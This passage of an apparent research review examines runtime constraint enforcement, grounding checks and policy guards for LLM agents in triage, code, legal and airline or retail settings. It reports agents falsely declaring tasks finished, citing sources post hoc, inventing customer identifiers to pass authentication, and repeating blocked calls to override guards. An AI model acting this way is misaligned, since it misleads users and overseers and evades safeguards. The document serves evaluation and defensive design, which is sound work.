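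Researchers who test agents have tried similar rules. Cao and colleagues object to scores that let strengths offset violations, so they disqualified every run that contained a violation. This lowered the share of tasks that their three models completed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%, and it changed the ranking of the models. *GroundEval* (2026) applies an intermediate penalty, multiplying an agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is its violation rate. A rate of 50% cuts the score to a quarter, but a rate of 1% lowers it by only about 2%, which is too lenient for a rare error that could kill someone.

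Mandatory rules also have a drawback, because a faulty one rejects good work every time it applies. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with SpecHarness, software that accepts a task as finished only when evidence shows that the agent has met every mandatory requirement. A requirement becomes mandatory only if the written instructions support it and it can be checked reliably, so vague or subjective requirements remain advice.

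When Li and colleagues removed SpecHarness's test of whether a check was reliable enough to block work, the system accepted bad results in 5.7% of runs instead of 6.9%, but the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 85.1% to 79.3%. A clinic would benefit from keeping its list of mandatory rules short and testing each one on runs that experts consider sound.

### Checking a call before it runs

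AgentLTL can also apply constraints while the agent is working. When the agent proposes a call, the software adds it to a copy of the trace and checks whether any constraint has become impossible to satisfy. If so, the software responds according to the severity that the constraint's author assigned to it. Otherwise, the call runs.

This works only for constraints with a bad prefix, a partial trace that no later call can fix. R1 has one, but R2 requires the agent to escalate after a red flag, so the software can check it only when the run ends. A rule on the number of calls needs both kinds of check, because the software can stop a fourth call when the rule allows three but can't tell that a call is missing until the end.

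The whole-sequence layer does not fully fit this scheme. Its scoring formula requires only that the tools appear in the trace in the right order, with other calls allowed in between. An agent that gets the order wrong could always start again, so the constraint has no bad prefix. Yet this layer accounted for 62,811 of about 135,000 interventions in the benchmark, so the check during the run must be stricter than the scoring formula. Anyone who uses both should confirm that they enforce the same rule.

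Authors can choose from four severities:

- Tolerate: the software logs a warning and runs the call.
- Block-and-warn: the software holds back the call and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
- Soft-block: the software holds back the call and reports an error. After a set number of blocked attempts, it ends the run.
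- Hard stop: the software holds back the call and ends the run at once. The benchmark did not use this setting.

### The benchmark and its baseline results

Elkoussy and Perez built the benchmark from eight arithmetic tools with meaningless names such as `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the right order from the names. The tasks follow 12 templates, which include loops, branches and list operations, at five levels of difficulty. The longest tasks need 50 tool calls. Software generates each task and a correct run, then derives the constraints from that run. Seven models each completed 360 runs with no enforcement, 360 with block-and-warn and 360 with soft-block.

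Without enforcement, every model scored lowest on the whole-sequence layer. Pass rates there ranged from 11% for Gemma-4-26B to 69% for Qwen3-Next-80B, while those for the branching, argument and call-count layers were mostly above 85%. Part of the gap comes from the strictness of the test, since a single misplaced call in a run of 50 fails the whole sequence.

An agent can answer correctly without following the written rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly, but its compliance score was 0.735 and it passed the whole-sequence check only 15% of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the rules more closely, with a compliance score of 0.874, but only 43.3% of its answers were correct.

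Elkoussy and Perez trace many of the ordering failures to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that the procedure puts in sequence. This is often harmless with arithmetic tools, because two independent sums come out the same in either order. It could be dangerous in triage, where an agent that requests the allergy record and recommends a drug in the same step makes both calls but chooses the drug before seeing the record.

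More recent models also missed some written instructions in a different test. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract 509 instructions from 87 tasks, most of them about producing files and other finished work. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 86.4% of them, the best result of seven models, and Claude Fable 5 followed 85.5%. The models declared tasks finished 29 to 38 percentage points more often than the official checks confirmed.

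### What enforcement changed

The table gives each model's compliance score, followed by its share of correct answers.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617; 32.5% | 0.717; 30.0% | 0.623; 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789; 50.8% | 0.961; 91.1% | 0.877; 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874; 43.3% | 0.829; 40.3% | 0.799; 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596; 55.6% | 0.867; 78.6% | 0.530; 32.5% |
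| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909; 98.9% | 0.896; 84.2% | 0.937; 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735; 94.4% | 0.823; 71.1% | 0.739; 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831; 82.8% | 0.891; 76.7% | 0.724; 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez's figures show accuracy gains for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although they write that it helped most models. The other five gave fewer correct answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by 23 points. An operator who adds this kind of guard to a capable model should measure its results again, since better compliance may come with worse answers.

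Block-and-warn also lets some violations through by design, because the software runs a blocked call if the model repeats it. This happened in about 3,200 of the 135,000 interventions, or 2.4%. That may be acceptable for a rule about tidy record-keeping, but it also lets an agent break a more serious rule, such as "never recommend a drug before reading the allergies", by repeating the call.

Soft-block has no such override, but it reduced performance more. Of the three settings, it produced the lowest compliance score for three models and the lowest accuracy for five, and all seven models answered fewer tasks correctly than with no enforcement. The drop in compliance is partly due to how the score is calculated. When soft-block ends a run early, the agent fails every constraint about steps it never reached, so a run that stopped safely can score worse than one that broke a rule and continued.

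Elkoussy and Perez use the difference between the two settings to diagnose models. A model that improves with block-and-warn but not with soft-block can correct its mistakes given enough attempts. They do not give a general explanation of when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

### The harm of stopping midway

In the benchmark, the only harm from interrupting a run is a wrong answer. Elkoussy and Perez warn that in real work, stopping can do harm because earlier calls may already have changed something. For example, an airline agent might cancel a passenger's old flight, and the guard might then block the new booking because the agent skipped an identity check. This would enforce the rule correctly but leave the passenger without a flight.

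In triage, stopping an agent to enforce one rule can cause it to break another. For example, an agent might try to recommend a painkiller to a patient with chest pain before reading the allergy record. A hard stop prevents the recommendation, but it also keeps the agent from escalating the case to a clinician, which it should have done next.

Hospitals have seen this problem with prescribing software. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others came off warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, though Bell and colleagues report no lasting harm.

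The same review supports keeping such checks. Of its 69 studies, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, including all four that isolated the effect of drug-allergy alerts, although most of the 69 studies were of poor quality. The trial is a warning about very strict blocks that clinicians cannot easily override when a patient needs the treatment.

Elkoussy and Perez mention that a guard can also respond to a violation by undoing the earlier calls or passing the case to a person, and say that the right choice depends on the task. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that detects a forbidden call while the model is still writing it, then goes back and has the model write a permitted one. This keeps the run going, but the permitted call may still be a poor choice for the patient. For the triage agent, the safest response to a blocked recommendation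 is probably to hand the case and its trace to a clinician.

### Training a model on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task 16 times and learns from the attempts that earn the most reward. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answering correctly, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched a correct run.

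On task patterns that the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. There were only 39 such tasks, so the model went from 3 correct answers to 18. When the researchers renamed the tools, accuracy rose by about as much and compliance rose by 0.125. This suggests that the model had learned something about following procedures that did not depend on particular tool names.

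On the full benchmark, the trained model also averaged 9 calls per run, down from 50 before training. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score, because the reward also included the other two parts. The compliance gain is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain, because the researchers trained the model to raise the compliance score.

Training made the model worse at one pattern, a simple nested loop. Its correct answers fell from 6 out of 7 to 1, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had produced very short traces that happened to satisfy the constraints without carrying out the loop, which partly accounts for its high score before training.

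### The conditions for sensitive use

Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the benchmark differs greatly from a clinic or a call centre. Its tools are synthetic and always return the same correct number for the same input. Real tools time out, return incomplete records and receive ambiguous requests, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to them. The six layers also leave out timing, privacy and coordination between agents. The constraints stay fixed during a run, but a real procedure may need to change when a lookup returns nothing.

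The experiments also did not cover how people write constraints. Software derived the benchmark's rules from correct runs, so no expert had to turn a written policy into a formula. A hospital would need someone to do that, and the three faulty versions of the allergy rule above show how easily a plausible formula can be wrong. The experiments cannot show whether experts would notice such faults on review.

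For sensitive settings, Elkoussy and Perez therefore require that domain experts write and review the constraints, and that the compliance score be treated as one signal among several, not as sufficient certification. For a triage agent, the other signals would include its rate of missed emergencies and patient outcomes.

Both conditions follow from the formula for the score, which compares the trace with the constraints but doesn't assess whether the constraints are good. Suppose a clinic requires its agent to complete a 20-question form before escalating any case, and a patient reports crushing chest pain at the first question. An agent that asks the other 19 questions and then escalates scores 1, while an agent that calls a clinician immediately breaks the rule and scores lower.

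## Checking that an answer comes from the retrieved sources

An agent can make every tool call a procedure requires, in the right order, and still tell the user something that no tool returned. R3 in the example triage procedure therefore requires any dose the agent states to appear in the protocol it retrieved. Elkoussy and Perez built and tested a general rule of this kind. Other teams have used language models to judge whether cited sources support medical and legal claims.

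### How retrieval-grounded answering works

The usual method for retrieval-grounded question answering is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers divide the source documents into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, a retriever finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, and a language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. An agent can also use tool calls to search and to open documents one by one.

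RAG lets an operator change the documents a model draws on without retraining it, but the model may still add information they don't contain. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites an earlier finding that specialised legal tools hallucinated (gave false or unsupported information) at rates of 17% to 33%.

Four properties of an answer are easy to confuse. For a dose that the triage agent gives, they are:

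- **Correctness:** the dose is right for this patient.
- **Retrieval:** the agent opened the protocol before answering.
- **Support:** the cited passage gives that dose for patients like this one.
- **Reliance:** the agent took the dose from the passage, and would have given a different dose if the passage had.

An agent can remember a dose from training, open the hospital's protocol because a rule requires it, and cite the passage that matches. The dose is correct and the passage supports it, but the agent did not rely on the passage. If the hospital later lowers the dose, the agent may still answer with the old one.

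### AgentLTL's grounding rule

The grounding rule requires every entity in the answer to appear in some tool output:

∀e ∈ ent(a). e ∈ out(τ)

The list ent(a) contains the entities that the final answer a names, such as file paths, identifiers and numbers, and out(τ) contains the entities in the tool outputs of the trace τ. Like AgentLTL's other rules, this rule needs only ordinary software, so it takes almost no compute to run.

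Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on questions about computer code, where entities are easy to recognise. Their software identifies file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer by their form. It then collects the path of every file the agent opened and the names those files define. The answer passes only if each of its entities is in that collection. A path the agent saw in a directory listing does not count unless the agent also opened the file, so the test is stricter than the formula.

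### The test on 16 code repositories

There were ten questions for each of 16 open-source Python repositories, which ranged from Flask, with 68,000 GitHub stars, to a small project with 733. Every question asked which file defines a particular function or class. Three models answered each question twice under each of two prompts, which produced 1,917 valid traces. The default prompt told the model to read the code and not rely on memory. The strict prompt told it to name only things it had seen in a file it opened, and to say it didn't know if it couldn't find the answer.

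| Model and prompt | Correct | Passes the rule | Correct and passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 11% | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 8% | 55% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 60% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 48% | 13% | 3% |

Under the default prompt, the two larger models found the right file about half the time, but none of their correct answers passed the rule. The most common reason for failing was that the agent opened no file and answered from the directory listing. A listing shows real file names, so some of these answers were probably informed guesses. Elkoussy and Perez suggest instead that the models were recalling the code from training, which is plausible for famous libraries.

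The strict prompt raised the pass rate for all three models, mostly through refusals in the two larger ones. Refusals made up about 11 of the 12 passes by Qwen3.5-397B and 30 of the 42 by Gemma-4-31B. The prompt also led Qwen3.5-397B to open an average of seven more files per run, and the model's share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points. About 308 of its 320 answers still named something that the rule could not find in an opened file, although the prompt expressly forbade this.

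Correctness under the default prompt fell from 52% on the most popular repositories to 24% on the least popular, according to the paper's main text. An appendix table reverses the group labels, but the number of runs in each group fits the main text. The drop is consistent with models relying on memory. However, Elkoussy and Perez point out that popular repositories also differ in size and complexity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory.

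Based on the percentages, about 400 answers in the whole experiment passed the rule, and only 36 of them (9%) were correct. Of the roughly 1,517 answers that failed, 45% were correct. Qwen3.5-9B produced about 340 of the 400 passes, so the contrast mainly reflects that model's tendency to open a file and then wrongly name it as the answer. The rule would have ranked this model first, although it was the least accurate of those tested.

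### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

A refusal passes the grounding rule because it names no entities to check. In triage, a refusal may be the safest response, for example if the agent cannot find a dose and refers the patient to a pharmacist. But an agent that refused every question would get a perfect grounding score, so a clinic should report refusals separately from supported answers.

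The rule also passes an answer that uses a real entity incorrectly. In the code test, a common error was to open a library's main file and name it as the location of a function defined elsewhere. These answers passed because the file path was in the trace.

The same can happen with doses. Suppose a protocol lists 300 mg for a child of 20 kg and 450 mg for a child of 30 kg. If an agent reads the wrong row and tells the parent of the smaller child to give 450 mg, R3 passes the answer because 450 mg appears in the protocol. If the rule accepts any tool output, as AgentLTL's general version does, it also passes a dose copied from another patient's record.

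Correct answers can fail the check for equally simple reasons. If the protocol gives 15 mg per kilogram and the agent calculates 300 mg for the 20 kg child, the number 300 may not appear in the trace. "Half a gram" fails where the protocol has "500 mg". Longer answers are more likely to fail because one unmatched name is enough. In one of the published runs, the software matched only 53 of the answer's 76 entities.

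Better-designed rules would prevent some of these errors. A rule could require the dose, the drug and the weight band to come from the same row, and any patient data to come from a call that named the right patient. If the agent had to do its arithmetic with a calculator tool, the result would appear in the trace, and another rule could check the calculator's inputs. Paraphrase is harder to handle because recognising it requires judging meaning.

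### The comparison with an LLM judge

Elkoussy and Perez also gave every trace to an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked whether the tool results supported every factual claim in the answer. The judge agreed with the rule on 77.6% of traces, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. Like the Fleiss' kappa in the Sentinel study, it allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

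The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both pass an answer 1.3% of the time and both fail it 74.0% of the time, so chance alone would give 75.4% agreement after rounding. The observed figure is only about two points higher:

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

Class imbalance inflates raw agreement. When both raters fail most answers, they agree often even if they disagree about nearly every answer that either of them passes. For Qwen3.5-397B under the default prompt, agreement reached 97.8% because both raters failed almost every answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose answers passed the rule about half the time, agreement was 53.9%.

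Imbalance also makes kappa unstable, because it leaves little room for agreement above chance. With the same pass rates, agreement on five more traces in every hundred would have raised kappa from 0.09 to about 0.29. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reports an extreme case in which three legal analysts all agreed on 80% of a small set of citations, but kappa was −0.07. A low kappa on lopsided data therefore does not by itself show that two raters disagree. The approximate number of traces with each combination of verdicts, calculated from the published rates, is more informative.

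| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule passes** | 47 | 354 |
| **Rule fails** | 76 | 1,440 |

The rule, the judge or both passed about 477 answers, but both passed only 47 of them, so they do disagree. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to consider an answer grounded. Their figures do not fit this, because about 76 of the 123 answers that the judge passed had failed the rule.

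No person labelled the traces for grounding, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the rule was right more often. The judge may have accepted supported paraphrases that the rule missed. Elkoussy and Perez also think the judge used its own knowledge of popular libraries to reject wrong answers, in which case its verdicts would partly measure correctness rather than grounding.

### Citation support in medical answers

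In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could confirm a medical answer from its quotations alone. They gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 synthetic questions, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim.

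Most models quoted accurately but did not quote enough to support their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but its quotation included the aspirin recommendation without a starting date.

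When the judge model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for many of the claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%. The earlier scores therefore do not mean that most of the claims were false. The gap between the two figures still matters in practice, because a busy clinician who reads only the quotation cannot tell which details come from the guideline and which the model added. The test was also fairly easy, because the team wrote each question from a guideline section that contained the answer.

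### Citation support in legal answers

Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The altered citations pointed to an unrelated case in the easiest version and to the wrong page of the right case in the hardest. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, GPT-5 accepted a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation included a false claim about what the page expressly stated.

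When Verma told GPT-5.4 to check the specific page, it caught 73% of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, up from 60%, but it also rejected 20% of valid citations, up from 13%. A text search would avoid some of this trade-off because it can detect missing quotations without a language model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

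In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) generated 3,396 short claims about New York Court of Appeals decisions and gave seven models each claim with the full decision. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. Across all seven, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted.

Some of the false claims replaced one name with another from the same decision. AgentLTL's rule would pass these claims because both names are in the source, but the language models caught 91% of them on average. The models did worse on claims that credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse, catching 86%.

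The labels in this benchmark come from the way the claims were generated, and some are debatable. One decision cited a traffic law only by its section number, and a claim about that decision described the offence in plain English as leaving the scene of an injury accident. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the description isn't in the decision. A lawyer who knows the statute might well accept it. Anyone measuring support first has to decide how much background knowledge a reader may use.

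### How well automated checkers agree with experts

LLM judges have agreed with people quite well on single medical claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians, and *MedProbeBench* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with the majority verdict of three senior medical experts.

| Test | LLM judge | People | Claims | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two of the paper's authors | 70 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
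| *MedAgent-R1* | GPT-5.5 | Two physicians | 300 | 0.82 |
| *MedProbeBench* | GPT-4.1 | Three medical experts | 200 | 0.79 |

These kappas are far higher than AgentLTL's 0.09, but the samples were different. *MedAgent-R1* oversampled claims that the judge had called fabricated, which gives a more even mix than would occur in a clinic. Even with this level of agreement, GPT-4.1's precision in *MedProbeBench* was 87.3%, so about one in eight of its positive verdicts was wrong by the experts' standard.

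Such a judge is more dependable for comparing systems, because its errors partly cancel out. In the *MedAgent-R1* sample, the physicians found that one model had fabricated support for 29.9% of its claims and another for 5.2%. GPT-5.5's figures were 31.8% and 4.7%.

Most of the disagreements there concerned small inferences. For example, a source advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, while GPT-5.5, the judge, accepted 68%. A stricter judge is safer for dosing claims but creates more work for reviewers.

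Experts also disagree with each other, particularly about claims that may be unsupported. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians compared claims with a patient's health record. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims written by a language model, but agreement fell to 34.0% where at least one clinician had marked a claim "not supported". The reference answers for a checker are therefore least reliable for the unsupported claims it is meant to catch.

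Judging whole answers is harder still. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions that doctors had asked in practice. The physicians agreed only slightly more than chance on which answer was easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09). LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. A general impression that an answer is well sourced, whether from a person or a model, is therefore poor evidence of grounding.

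### Testing whether the agent relied on a source

A trace can show that the agent opened a document before answering, but not that the answer came from that document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had answered from memory and then attached a source that fitted, which they call post-rationalisation.

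*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage describing the plot of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage.

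Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it gives only indirect evidence about where the original answer came from, because the model may have used the right passage the first time.

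An operator could test more directly whether an answer depends on a source by changing the source. For instance, a clinic could alter a dose in a test copy of the triage protocol and see whether the agent's answer changes with it. If the agent still gives the old dose, it is answering from memory, even if its citations look correct.

### What to check by source, by claim and by expert

Software can check the source itself by confirming that a document exists, that it is the version in force and that a record belongs to the right patient. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) states that a real legal source may still fail to justify a claim because of its jurisdiction, date or status. These checks require someone to maintain a register of current sources.

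Each claim in an answer can be checked against the passage it cites. A text search can check whether every quotation and dose appears in the passage. An LLM judge can then assess whether the passage supports the claim and applies to the patient. People should review a sample of the claims the judge accepts as well as those it rejects, because reviewing only the rejections would miss unsupported claims that the judge accepted.

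A clinician or lawyer has to decide which sources the agent may use, how much inference a claim can require and still count as supported, and whether the sources are right. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fully supported claim may still be incorrect or unsafe, for example because the guideline it relies on is out of date.

Suppose a hospital halves the maximum dose of a drug but leaves the old protocol in the search index. The agent retrieves the old protocol, copies the dose exactly and cites the right section. The answer passes the grounding rule, and an LLM judge confirms that the passage supports it, but it tells the patient to take up to twice the permitted dose. Checking that the protocol is current would catch this mistake. If the current protocol misprinted the dose, however, an answer that copied it would pass both the grounding rule and the version check, while an agent that ignored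 the protocol and gave the correct dose from memory would fail the grounding rule.

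## Airline and retail service tasks: what agents do after a forbidden action is blocked

A customer-service agent's mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer, because its tool calls change bookings, orders and payments. Software called a runtime guard can check each proposed call and block forbidden changes, but the customer still needs help afterwards. AgentLTL's stricter blocking setting lowered accuracy for all seven models on arithmetic tasks. For customer service, most of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench.

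### The τ-bench tasks

In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight or change a delivery address. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. The airline policy allows a refund, for instance, if the customer booked within the last 24 hours or bought travel insurance. The agent must verify who the customer is and get explicit confirmation before making an irreversible change. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state.

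These tasks are a fair model of much enterprise work. The policy is written in ordinary language, the records are shared, and some changes are hard to undo. For example, an airline may resell a cancelled seat within minutes. However, the score depends on the final state of the database, so an agent that skips the identity check but happens to serve the right person still gets full marks.

τ²-bench adds a telecom domain. In 24 of its 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse.

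### Safe and unsafe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, separate successes that followed the rules from those that did not. For run i, let rᵢ be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if not, and let vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 if it broke none. Over n runs:

- Success rate: SR = Σ rᵢ / n
- Safe success rate: SSR = Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ) / n
- Unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR

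Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and leaves the database in the correct state in six, but in two of those six it changes a booking without verifying the customer. Its success rate is 60%, its safe success rate is 40% and its unsafe success rate is 20%.

Blocking a forbidden action raises the safe success rate only when the agent finds a permitted way to finish the task. Suppose a guard blocks both unverified changes. If the agent then verifies the customers and tries again, the safe success rate rises from 40% to 60%. If it gives up, the unsafe success rate falls to zero, but the safe success rate stays at 40% and the two customers leave without help.

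### The verifier-tax study

Sah and colleagues compared three agent designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes a call and the system runs it immediately.
- **Triad:** the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier accepts or rejects it using general checks.
- **Triad-Safety:** as Triad, but the verifier also has the company's rules.

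The actor could revise a rejected proposal, with three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system ran the last one anyway, which happened in only 28 episodes. The team tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each combination ran three times, giving 2,970 episodes.

| Model and domain | Success: Tool-Calling | Success: Triad-Safety | Safe success: Tool-Calling | Safe success: Triad-Safety |
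|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was GLM-4-9B with plain Triad on airline tasks, at 5.3%. The two designs with a verifier also needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The "verifier tax" in the paper's title refers to this extra computation.

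Without a verifier, safe success was close to zero, and adding one left it there or raised it slightly. The table therefore doesn't support the survey by Dantas and colleagues, which lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

The 94% figure, from GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, is also hard to reconcile with the other results. An audit of the logs found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes across the three designs. With Triad-Safety, at most 157 of the 345 retail episodes included any intervention. Therefore, in more than a third of those 345 episodes, the agent broke a rule and the verifier rejected nothing. The 94% figure almost certainly leaves out many of the violations that the audit counted.

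### What recovery meant in this study

Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of episodes with at least one intervention that still end in success. They report rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. The retail rate for GPT-OSS-20B is based on three safety rejections, none of which was followed by success. When the study counts interventions more broadly, retail recovery rates are 6% to 17%.

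Recovery in this sense includes unsafe success, where the agent completes the task but breaks a rule. GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety recovered in about 21% of its interrupted airline episodes, but its safe success rate there was zero, so it broke a rule each time it recovered.

Measuring the effect of being blocked also requires comparing low recovery rates with success rates in undisturbed runs. Across the two verifier designs, agents succeeded in only 21.3% of episodes with no rejection or tool error, compared with 18.7% of episodes with rejections only. Success fell to 7.7% in episodes with both a rejection and a tool error.

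### How invented identifiers got past authentication

Before changing an order, a retail agent has to find the customer's account using details the customer supplies. In one published episode, the customer was reluctant to share them, so the agent made up a name and postcode. The lookup tool returned an account, and the agent continued. τ-bench recorded a success because the final database was correct.

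The tool's weakness is that it checks whether the details match an account but not where they came from. This episode would satisfy a rule that requires a lookup before any change, because the lookup happened.

The published episode of an agent inventing identifiers comes from the Tool-Calling design, which has no verifier, so blocking cannot have caused it. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless describe the invented identifiers as a way around blocked actions.

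Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. This is similar to the grounding rule for answers, but applies to the arguments of a tool call. The software would also have to accept details that the customer typed, and the check would not show that the customer was telling the truth. A company can avoid much of the problem by having customers log in before the chat starts, so that the model never supplies the customer's identity.

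### How strong the evidence is

Both models are small by current standards, and Sah and colleagues note that larger ones may recover differently. The team used a script to label violations and cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test. The audit defines a violation as including any identifier not grounded in retrieved data. Depending on how the script applied that definition, it may have counted some correct details from customers as violations.

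Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims in the field with GRADE, a scale from medicine that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Seven claims, including the verifier tax, received the lowest grade, Very Low, meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The verifier tax lost three levels because its evidence came from a single study with methodological limits and a narrow setting. A follow-up search to 30 August 2026 found no independent replication, but it did find a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks without breaking any safety constraint. This result fits the general pattern, although the benchmark did not test blocking.

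### Blocking stronger models

Later experiments show what happens when a guard blocks more capable agents, though they don't repeat the study. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested three models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench with two kinds of guard. ToolGuard uses code generated from the policy to check a call's arguments and the database. PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the whole conversation and tells the agent what is missing. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

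| Model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refuse every forbidden request, but the share of legitimate changes it completed in all four attempts fell from 50% to 19%. Code that checks only the tool call and the database cannot determine whether the customer has confirmed the booking. Kang and colleagues count 29 of 43 airline requirements as depending on the dialogue or earlier tool results.

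Another team's 2026 test of six assistants, *TACT-Bench*, found the reverse. PolicyGuard lowered performance on ordinary requests for every assistant, by an average of 5.9 points, while ToolGuard raised it for five of the six. PolicyGuard blocked between 18% and 38% of the legitimate changes. A guard's benefit evidently depends on the tasks and the set-up, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

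In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models with a guard that enforces formal rules. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action for only 5.5% of blocked actions, or 9.1% when the guard explained the refusal. Even so, task success fell only from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% with explanations.

The recovery rate for blocked actions can therefore be low even when few completed tasks are lost. Some blocked actions were forbidden outright, so agents were right to give up on them. Others were unnecessary, such as telecom agents' attempts to operate the customer's own phone. Violations were also rarer than in the verifier-tax study. In 28 of 1,390 runs without the guard, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data.

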